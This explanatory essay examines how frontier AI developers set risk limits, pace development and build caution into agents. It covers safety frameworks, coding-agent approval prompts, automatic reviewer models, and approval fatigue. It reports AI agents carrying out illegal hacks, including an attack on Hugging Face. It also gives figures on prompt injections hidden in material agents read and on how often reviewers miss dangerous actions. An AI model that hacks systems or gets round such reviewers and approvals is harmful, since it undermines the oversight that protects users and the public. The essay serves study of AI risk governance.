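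Customers also can't reward safety they don't notice. A business may see that an agent follows instructions, but it cannot easily tell how well the developer has protected the public from a rare catastrophe.

Preventing accidents benefits the whole industry. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any advanced AI could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that would harm its business. This gives each developer a reason to care about its competitors' safety, but too weak a reason to pay for its own. Suppose an accident at any one of five developers would cost each of them 100. A developer would not spend 200 to prevent its own accident, because it would save itself only 100. But if all five had to spend the 200, each would avoid losses of 500.

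A rule requiring all developers to pay would therefore help everyone, including the developers. It might also help large developers more than small ones. If compliance cost $100 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.2 per cent of its current revenue, while a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 20 per cent. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for this reason. His later proposals would apply only to the most advanced developers and exempt smaller companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That exemption weakens the accusation, although the rules could still slow a newcomer that was about to catch up.

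Refusing business is a more convincing sign that a developer will give up profit for its principles. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan writes that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could cause other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. The refusal seems to reflect a moral limit more than risk aversion, since it exposed the company to a large and unpredictable loss.

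### The dispute over pacing

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that agents had begun to carry out illegal hacks, including an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies and democratic governments agree on a common pace, and that governments seek agreements with China. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators this access. Altman supported the call and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

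Others in the industry disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported that month. But leaving the decision to each company works only if even the least careful one takes enough care. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, had objected to Amodei's warnings in June 2025, arguing that the way to make AI safe was to develop it in the open. Openness would help outsiders find faults, but in the race model it could also show developers how close their rivals are.

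A more common objection is that a developer that slows down alone just lets another take the lead. Anthropic used this argument earlier in 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if safety fell too far behind. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

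Whether the objection is right depends on how likely the rival is to overtake and how dangerous its model would be. Suppose a leading developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it hurries and a 5 per cent chance if it waits, while a rival that overtook it would have a 20 per cent chance. Waiting reduces the overall danger as long as the rival has less than a one-in-three chance of overtaking. If the rival's risk is only 10 per cent, waiting is safer unless the rival is certain to overtake. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on the rival being clearly more dangerous, which every developer has an interest in believing about its competitors.

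The objection also assumes that a developer must be in the lead to influence safety. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, has drawn attention to the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But thezvi notes that Amodei accepts a company can also set an example from second place.

A joint slowdown would let a developer be cautious without losing its lead, but agreeing to one may break competition law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei suggested governments grant limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety. Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because they could be profitable. Developers would spend less on new models, sell each one for longer and have less need to cut prices. A developer that cared nothing about safety might support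 a joint slowdown, so calling for one is weaker evidence of a company's caution than slowing down alone.

Anthropic announced such a delay on 30 November. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also said American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, a six-week delay could erase a large part of any lead Anthropic has over OpenAI or Google, but would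 be much less likely to put China ahead.

Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on its successors, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, Diario TI reports. He described Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could abandon them if its rivals do not follow.

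## How companies write their risk limits down

A safety framework is supposed to be harder to abandon than experimental measures such as Anthropic's waiting period and training delay. The developer publishes it before knowing which model will reach a limit or how much a pause would cost.

Most frameworks turn an attitude to risk into a rule in the same way. The developer names a dangerous capability, decides what level of it is too dangerous without safeguards, and tests its models. If a model reaches that level, the developer adds the required safeguards or stops. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the ability to help people make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A model reaches the level if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic promises to protect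 such models with filters that block dangerous answers and with security against theft.

### Where the attitude to risk enters

A more risk-averse developer can set a lower limit, or it can keep the same limit and change the burden of proof. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at 100 points on a test, two developers both set their limit there, and the scores have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. One developer adds safeguards only when it is 90 per cent confident that a model is above 100, so it waits for a score of 113. The other adds them unless it is 90 per cent confident that the model is below 100, so it acts at a score of 87. If a model's true level is 100, the first developer adds safeguards 10 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. The second developer also restricts harmless models more often, including 24 per cent of those whose true level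 is 80.

Anthropic moved towards the stricter burden of proof in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below each limit.

A company's attitude to risk also depends on who makes the final decision and whether they may weigh benefits against the danger. The table compares four companies on these points. For OpenAI, it uses the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it uses the *Frontier Safety Framework* and the *Frontier AI Framework*. The dates matter because companies revise these documents often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

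| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meta, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level that triggers action | Significant help with weapons, opportunity for serious sabotage by AI, or doubled pace of AI progress | "High" if a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, "Critical" if it could open new ones | "Critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | "High" if a model significantly helps with a catastrophic attack, "Critical" if it uniquely enables one |
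| Burden of proof | A strong argument for safety, though for some dangers only as a recommendation to the industry | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety case, meaning a structured argument that the risk is acceptable | An assessment that the remaining risk is moderate or lower before release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and the trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies | A leadership team |
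| Benefits | The company explains whether benefits to the world justify the risks | The main test is whether safeguards are sufficient | The company balances security against innovation and access | The company considers benefits and risks together |

No regulator or outside auditor can veto a release under any of these frameworks. At Anthropic, the two people who judge whether a risk assessment is adequate also decide on the resulting development and release plans. One of them, the chief executive, is also responsible for revenue.

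Letting a company count benefits avoids the mistake in the invoice example, where counting suppliers' losses but not users' gains led to the worse choice on average. But it also gives the company more room to approve what it already wants to do. Anthropic counts the advantages of advancing its own capabilities, such as being better able to contribute to safety research and policy. A developer that believes the world is better off if it leads can use this argument for almost any model.

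### Acting without proof

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High in cyber capability. A model at that level could, for example, automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out.

Anthropic has taken similar precautions. In May 2025 it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's limit for automating AI research, but said that reaching the limit was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

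Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of gambles with unknown odds, could explain such decisions. Suppose adding safeguards would cause a developer a loss of 10 through lost sales and refused requests, while releasing a dangerous model without them would cause a loss of 100. The developer's best estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous is 8 per cent, but anything from 2 to 30 per cent seems credible. On the best estimate, the expected loss without safeguards is 8, so a risk-neutral developer leaves them out. At the top of the range it is 30, so a developer that uses Γ-maximin, which compares options by their lowest expected values, adds them. A developer that takes a weighted average of the two estimates adds them if the pessimistic one gets more than one-eleventh of the weight, so even slight ambiguity aversion is enough to change the decision.

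However, a risk-neutral developer might make the same choice. If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 100, it would add the safeguards at any probability above 1 per cent. When the possible harm is that large, being unable to rule out a danger may be reason enough to act.

More information could show which explanation is right. Suppose further tests narrowed the range to 6–9 per cent and left the best estimate at 8. The ambiguity-averse developer, facing a possible loss of 100, would now remove the safeguards because even the worst credible estimate no longer justifies them, while the risk-neutral developer, facing a possible loss of 1,000, would keep them. OpenAI has not published the probabilities behind its decision, so its choice alone does not show that it is ambiguity-averse.

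The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five conditions that a danger must meet before OpenAI tracks it. It must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that this limits the framework to specific dangers that somebody has already identified and can measure. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

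OpenAI can therefore be cautious about whether a model has reached a known limit and still leave out the dangers whose probability or size is hardest to establish. It has a practical reason to leave them out, since engineers cannot test for a danger that nobody has defined. But a developer that consistently disliked unknown odds would also want some protection against those dangers, such as a slower release or a limit on autonomy.

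### Limits that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put the safeguards its policy required in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI, explains that the old policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

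Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, so it now prefers to describe the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make.

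Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that exceeds its limit for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

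These promises do not cover a close race against careless rivals, when a commercial developer is under the most pressure to continue. Where they do apply, caution puts Anthropic at relatively little disadvantage, because it either has a lead or is matching what others already do. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so, but it has not promised to.

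Critics say the change broke a promise. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy. It had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on Karnofsky's post answers that Anthropic could have made the original promise conditional if that was what it meant, and calls the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a massive change.

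The warning makes it hard to argue that Anthropic had no right to revise the policy, but a reader could reasonably have taken a clear rule about when to pause as a promise to pause. Staff who joined because of that rule also cannot easily undo that decision.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions on this. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and would say publicly that it was making an adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its own safeguards more protective.

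The reasoning behind such clauses is that attackers can use the rival's model anyway, so strict safeguards on a second model prevent little extra harm. The danger that one developer adds to what others already create is called marginal risk. Even if each company calculates its marginal risk correctly, the companies can together leave a large risk in place. Suppose one unprotected model creates a 10 per cent chance of a major attack, and each further one adds 1 percentage point. Five unprotected models then create a 14 per cent chance. If only one company adds safeguards, the chance falls by just one point, but if all five do, it falls to zero.

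Anthropic tries to make it harder to justify going ahead with a model by arguing that it adds little to the risk rivals' models already pose. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if this marginal risk is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Google DeepMind has been less specific, saying that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's definition of Critical risk covers only models that would uniquely enable an attack, so it excludes a model if attackers could carry out the attack without it.

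### Putting a number on acceptable risk

None of the four frameworks states what probability of catastrophe the company accepts. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But a promise to minimise the risk of such harm "sufficiently" could mean accepting one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

Regulators in other industries use numbers to define acceptable risk. Aviation authorities require each failure condition that could destroy an airliner, such as a total loss of flight controls, to be extremely improbable, which they generally interpret as about one in a billion per hour of flight. They also do not allow any single failure, however improbable, to cause such a condition. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for damage to a reactor's core. Across the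 country's 94 reactors, that amounts to about a 1 per cent chance of core damage each year. The benchmark for a large early release of radiation is ten times stricter.

A numerical limit can also show how risk-averse a regulator is. Under a Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites, the probability of an accident that kills at least 10 people should be no more than one in 100,000 a year. For at least 100 deaths, the limit is one in 10 million. The limit is 100 times lower for ten times as many deaths, whereas a regulator that cared only about the expected number of deaths would make it about ten times lower. If the Dutch rule extended to 1,000 deaths, near the bottom of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the limit would be one in a billion a year.

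In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that AI companies set limits on the probability and severity of harm, and use these risk limits to choose limits on capability. They say companies should still rely mainly on the capability limits when making individual decisions, because current estimates of the probability of harm are too unreliable. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman and colleagues (2025) are less inclined to wait for better data and advise companies to aim for good limits rather than perfect ones.

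The estimates are unreliable partly because rare disasters are hard to test for. To be 95 per cent confident that something happens less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without an occurrence, and the trials have to resemble real use. Nuclear engineers get around this by combining the failure rates of separate parts. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. But two safety filters on an AI model may share a weakness, so their failures may not be independent. If the first filter misses one attack in 100 and the second misses half of those, one attack in 200 gets past both.

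In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds. This is a good reason to apply a numerical limit to the danger that remains after safeguards, but not to go without one. Engineers also made airliners safer by changing the odds.

Stating a risk limit as a number would make disagreement easier to see. Two executives who both call a risk "low" may discover that one means 1 per cent and the other means one in a million. But staff who know the limit may keep adjusting uncertain estimates until the estimates fall just below it.

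### Do the frameworks constrain decisions?

So far, the frameworks seem to have influenced which safeguards companies build more than whether they go ahead. Under Anthropic's framework, for example, a developer reaches the limit for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automation is plausibly a major reason. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one, so if AI systems normally improved ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year.

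Even this definition left much to judgement. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress in AI, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it added that the limit would not apply if the overall pace was constant or slowing, even if progress was much faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify when progress would become self-reinforcing, which a steady pace would not show.

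In August, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version of that report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had passed the limit by mid-July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the limit had not been passed.

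On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had reached the limit. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Acting on a forecast makes sense here because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. The decision also counts against the suspicion that Anthropic would keep redefining the limit to avoid reaching it.

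Anthropic did not have to stop when it passed the limit. At this level, it plans to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for threats, do ambitious research on security, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. If it leaves important information out of a public risk report, it must also let an outside reviewer see the full version. The more demanding standards, such as a strong argument that even malicious employees could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, are recommendations to the industry.

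Three weeks later, Anthropic announced the training delay and the 14-day wait. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, staff used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, and Amodei said the delay would last longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory. The policy's conditional promises probably did not require the delay, since leading US developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. The judgement of Anthropic's leaders therefore seems to have mattered more than the written rule.

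Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster.

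A written limit can still change a developer's decision if breaking it would hurt the developer. Suppose a developer would lose 100 units of value by pausing, and 30 in lost trust and departing staff by breaking a public promise to pause. Without the promise, a self-interested developer pauses only if it expects to lose more than 100 by continuing. With the promise, it pauses if it expects to lose more than 70. But if it can revise the promise in advance and lose only 10, it pauses only if it expects to lose more than 90, and the promise has lost most of its effect. Anthropic dropped its pledge before it faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful rivals continued.

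Vague wording weakens a promise because nobody can show that the company broke it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits OpenAI with paying more attention to the danger of models acting against their developer's intentions during internal use. But it criticises the company for not saying how confident it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

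Laws can penalise developers for breaking their promises. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars will not base a release decision on a fine that small, but a public finding that it broke its own rules might do more damage. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it punishes them for breaking their own limits but does not say how strict those limits must be. Anthropic handles legal requirements in documents separate from its main policy. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic's compliance framework for containing no binding provisions on internal use.

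## How caution is built into agents

Safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophes. Developers deal with an agent's smaller, everyday risks, such as deleting the wrong file or paying an invoice twice, through product design. They choose how much risk the agent takes by default, which actions need a person's approval, and how easily the user can change these settings.

### Whose attitude to risk an agent should have

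Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two kinds of agent. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk as closely as it can. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer chooses the attitude to risk, and users pick the tool that suits them.

Retirement savers already choose among ready-made portfolios that reflect different attitudes to risk. In an illustration by the investment firm Charles Schwab, a conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1 per cent a year between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14 per cent, while an aggressive one would have returned 10 per cent, with a maximum loss of 44 per cent. Savers can also choose a moderate portfolio, but the firm has ruled out the extremes by offering none that is all stocks or all bonds.

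Whether a proxy is better depends partly on whether people care about risk for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser puts a cautious client's savings into a gamble that could lose everything, and the client ends up slightly richer than a safe investment would have made them. A client who cares only about money has lost nothing, but one who also minds having their savings gambled with has lost something they valued, even though the gamble paid off. The agent's job matters too. An assistant that writes emails in someone's name should take the risks that person would take, because recipients will treat the emails as that person's own.

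Proxies are hard to build well because people's attitudes can conflict. Someone who prefers the safe option in every investment may also want to be sure of a comfortable retirement, which a lifetime of safe options makes less likely. A proxy has to decide which preference to copy. Proxies are also harder to test, because they behave differently for each user. A developer can publish how often each version of a travel agent made its users miss flights and how long they waited at airports, but a proxy's record with one user is little help in predicting how it will treat another.

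Developers can also combine the two approaches. An agent might copy the user's attitude to risk within fixed limits, or start from the developer's default and move part of the way towards the user's. In either case, the developer has to decide how the agent should treat a user it knows nothing about.

### Buchak's principle

Buchak says we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk only when we don't know the person's own attitude. For a group, she concludes that we should choose as its most cautious reasonable member would. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to drive them without working seatbelts, but wouldn't need permission to repair the seatbelts and arrive late, even if it turned out that everyone would have preferred to go without the repair.

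According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, Buchak does not justify giving missed gains less weight than losses, but argues that doing so is part of our shared moral framework. They argue that this weighting is already strongly risk-averse. If they are right, the principle cannot be a neutral reason for building cautious agents.

Choosing a default is like choosing a medical test, a comparison taken from the philosopher Elliott Sober. One tuberculosis kit misses 10 per cent of cases and gives a false alarm to 1 per cent of healthy people. Another misses 1 per cent and gives a false alarm to 10 per cent. Suppose 100 people in a group of 2,000 are ill. Switching from the first kit to the second would catch nine more cases and cause 171 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if missing a case is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If the illness were rarer, a missed case would have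 to be worse still. A developer choosing a default therefore needs to know how many users it will suit and how bad each kind of mismatch is.

In this invented example, an agent orders stock for ten shop owners. A small order is certain to earn 20. A large one has an 80 per cent chance of earning 100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 100. Two owners are risk-neutral. The other eight are risk-averse in Buchak's sense, six of them moderately, with r(p) = p², and two strongly, with r(p) = p³. The risk-neutral owners value the large order at its average return of 60, the moderately risk-averse at 28 and the strongly risk-averse at 2.4, so eight of the ten would prefer it to the small order. Under Buchak's principle, the agent should place the small order. By the owners' own valuations, that choice makes the two strongly risk-averse owners better off by a total of about 35 and the other eight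 worse off by a total of 128.

The seatbelt example is persuasive partly because an unbelted passenger might die, while a delayed one would only be late. If a passenger were bleeding and the car were on its way to a hospital, few people would think the driver could stop to repair the seatbelts without asking. In the original example, even a risk-neutral driver has good reason to repair them.

However, losses often do more damage than missed gains of the same size. People sign leases and plan retirements based on what they already have, so a loss can upset their plans in a way that missing an unexpected gain does not. But a proper estimate of the damage already includes this effect, so it is no reason to give losses extra weight afterward. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore seem right that the principle needs a separate argument for its caution.

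The principle is more convincing as a rule about permission. A developer that doesn't know how a user feels about a gamble can usually ask, and Buchak's exception for known attitudes then applies. Learning those attitudes may not take long, since in the experiment on stating and showing preferences, an agent learned as much from two of a person's past choices as from their written instructions. Starting cautiously does little harm if the agent soon adjusts, but much more if the developer sells everyone the same cautious agent and never lets them change it.

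Whether an agent acts as its user's proxy or is chosen from a menu of tools, its developer still has to decide how it should treat harm to people other than the user. Users can accept a risk to their own savings but not to a stranger's, so developers have reason to limit what an agent may do, even for a user who is very willing to take risks.

### How IBM's engineers make agents safer

The interviews at IBM show how staff make such choices. Lee and colleagues spoke for about an hour with each of 35 people from different product teams, who were building agents for uses such as customer support, banking and company IT. Before the interview, each person chose the three principles, such as fairness or reliability, that most concerned them. In the interview, they ranked five risks they had rated as relevant to their product and explained the order. Each then drew a diagram of one risk their team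 had tried to reduce, showing its causes, its consequences and the safeguards against both.

They mostly ranked risks by the damage to the product or the business. Fourteen gave weight to how well the agent did its task, 13 to whether people would use it, 12 to failures after launch, 11 to breaking regulations and nine to the priorities of clients or the business. Only three of the 35 had chosen human, social and environmental wellbeing as one of their three principles, and only two fairness. Lee and colleagues contrast this with a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, in which jobs and privacy were among the main worries about AI.

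Fourteen of the staff did raise the danger that an agent would leak company secrets or personal information. One of them ranked leaks of personal data to outside tools highly because clients always worried about them, which suggests that a harm gets more attention when paying clients also fear it. Another put off dealing with the danger that an agent would exploit users' trust because it came later in the product's schedule.

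The restrictions they placed on their agents were of four kinds.

| What the engineers limited | Number of the 35 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 7 | The user can revise the agent's plan before it acts |
| Tools and environment | 8 | Each tool has one narrow purpose, or the user can undo the agent's actions |
| Goals | 5 | The agent attempts only easier problems |
| Adaptability | 15 | The agent follows fixed steps or gives answers in a fixed format |

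The most common of these limits was on adaptability rather than autonomy. Fixed steps make an agent do the same thing each time, which makes it easier to test and stops small errors from accumulating. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it has only a 36 per cent chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. But an agent that follows fixed steps cannot deal with problems its engineers did not foresee.

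The 12 people who described a trade-off with performance were therefore often describing a direct effect of the safeguard. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". A larger group of 22 complained that safeguards added engineering work, which continued after launch as new kinds of attack appeared. Ten said that safety work competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. So a company may leave out a safeguard because nobody had time to build it, even if its managers would have accepted it.

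Other safeguards left the agent's abilities unchanged. Fourteen people added checks on the agent's work, often by a second AI model, and nine restricted which data or tools it could reach. But 17 worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, since many relied on the same kind of model as the agent.

None of this measures anyone's attitude to risk, because Lee and colleagues did not offer the staff gambles or ask what chance of failure they would accept. One engineer wanted an IT agent to succeed at least 80 per cent of the time because below that it would do more harm than good. A risk-neutral person could set a limit for the same reason. Another gave priority to leaks of confidential data partly because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. That could be ambiguity aversion, or a reasonable guess that a poorly understood danger is larger.

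The study also covers only one company, IBM, and relies on what participants said about their own work. All of them had experience of reducing risks in agents, so they may have been more alert to danger than most. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, some of them heavily regulated, and a company that sells to consumers might worry about different failures.

### Approval prompts and how people use them

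Coding agents give the clearest evidence on how cautious designs work in practice, because their developers have published figures. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction that can do anything from listing files to erasing them). In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic called this default "purposefully conservative" and said that it prevented people from starting a large task and walking away.

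OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an area of the computer with enforced boundaries. By default, it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands within the sandbox, but needs approval to go further, for instance to use the internet. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve an action once or all actions of that type for the session. OpenAI's documentation also describes rules that users can write to allow, forbid or require approval for particular commands.

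Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone does not show carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. It is more revealing that many users avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with these prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Some of these rules allowed every command, and many allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff also allowed every command beginning with "python".

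Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, the same decline in attention that contributed to the Uber crash. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and people with something to lose might read more carefully.

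Users pay more attention to some questions than to others. They reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual actions. Some of those plan rejections must be about quality, not safety. Even so, a developer that wants people to supervise an agent would probably do better to ask a few important questions than hundreds of trivial ones.

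### Replacing the person with a second model

Both companies responded by having another AI model decide on most requests. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April 2026. Anthropic made its own, auto mode, the default for individual and small-team users of Claude Code in August, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. Large companies had to switch it on themselves at first, which gave their administrators time to examine it.

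| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Manual setting | Asks before each file change and shell command | Asks before leaving the sandbox |
| Automatic setting | A model reviews most actions other than reading files and editing the project | A second agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox |
| Main actions it tries to block | Irreversible deletion, sending data outside, weakening security, skipping required reviews | Deleting or exposing data, weakening security, running untrusted code |
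| After repeated refusals | Returns to manual approval after three in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent |
| Least cautious setting | No approval requests | No sandbox and no approval requests |

Using a reviewer instead of manual approval makes the agents far more autonomous. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with Codex's use within OpenAI. The agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer alternative for four of those and stops to ask the user about the remaining three, whereas under manual approval it would have stopped 720 times.

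The agents may also have become safer. Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to testers. The testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

If a quarter of users switched off manual approval and the rest were as attentive as the testers, it would stop only about 10 per cent of dangerous commands. The automatic reviewer would still stop 80 per cent if a tenth of users switched it off. A default that looks more cautious can therefore protect people less, because users get annoyed and ignore it or turn it off.

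Anthropic's figures from real use point the same way but are weaker evidence, because people who chose auto mode may have had different habits or given the agent different tasks. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, though OpenAI had since updated its reviewer.

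### How cautious the reviewer should be

Developers also have to decide how cautious to make an automatic reviewer, because blocking more dangerous actions means blocking more harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of its reviewer, which had two stages. A quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. A second stage reconsidered whatever the first had blocked, which cut the false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent, or about nine of the 52 dangerous actions.

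The attitude to risk that this choice implies depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one in 1,000 of the actions under review is dangerous, then for every 10,000 actions the second stage avoids about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. A risk-neutral developer would add the second stage only if a dangerous action did less than about 780 times as much harm as a needless block. Adding it seems too permissive if the dangerous action wipes a company's database and the needless block only makes the agent try again.

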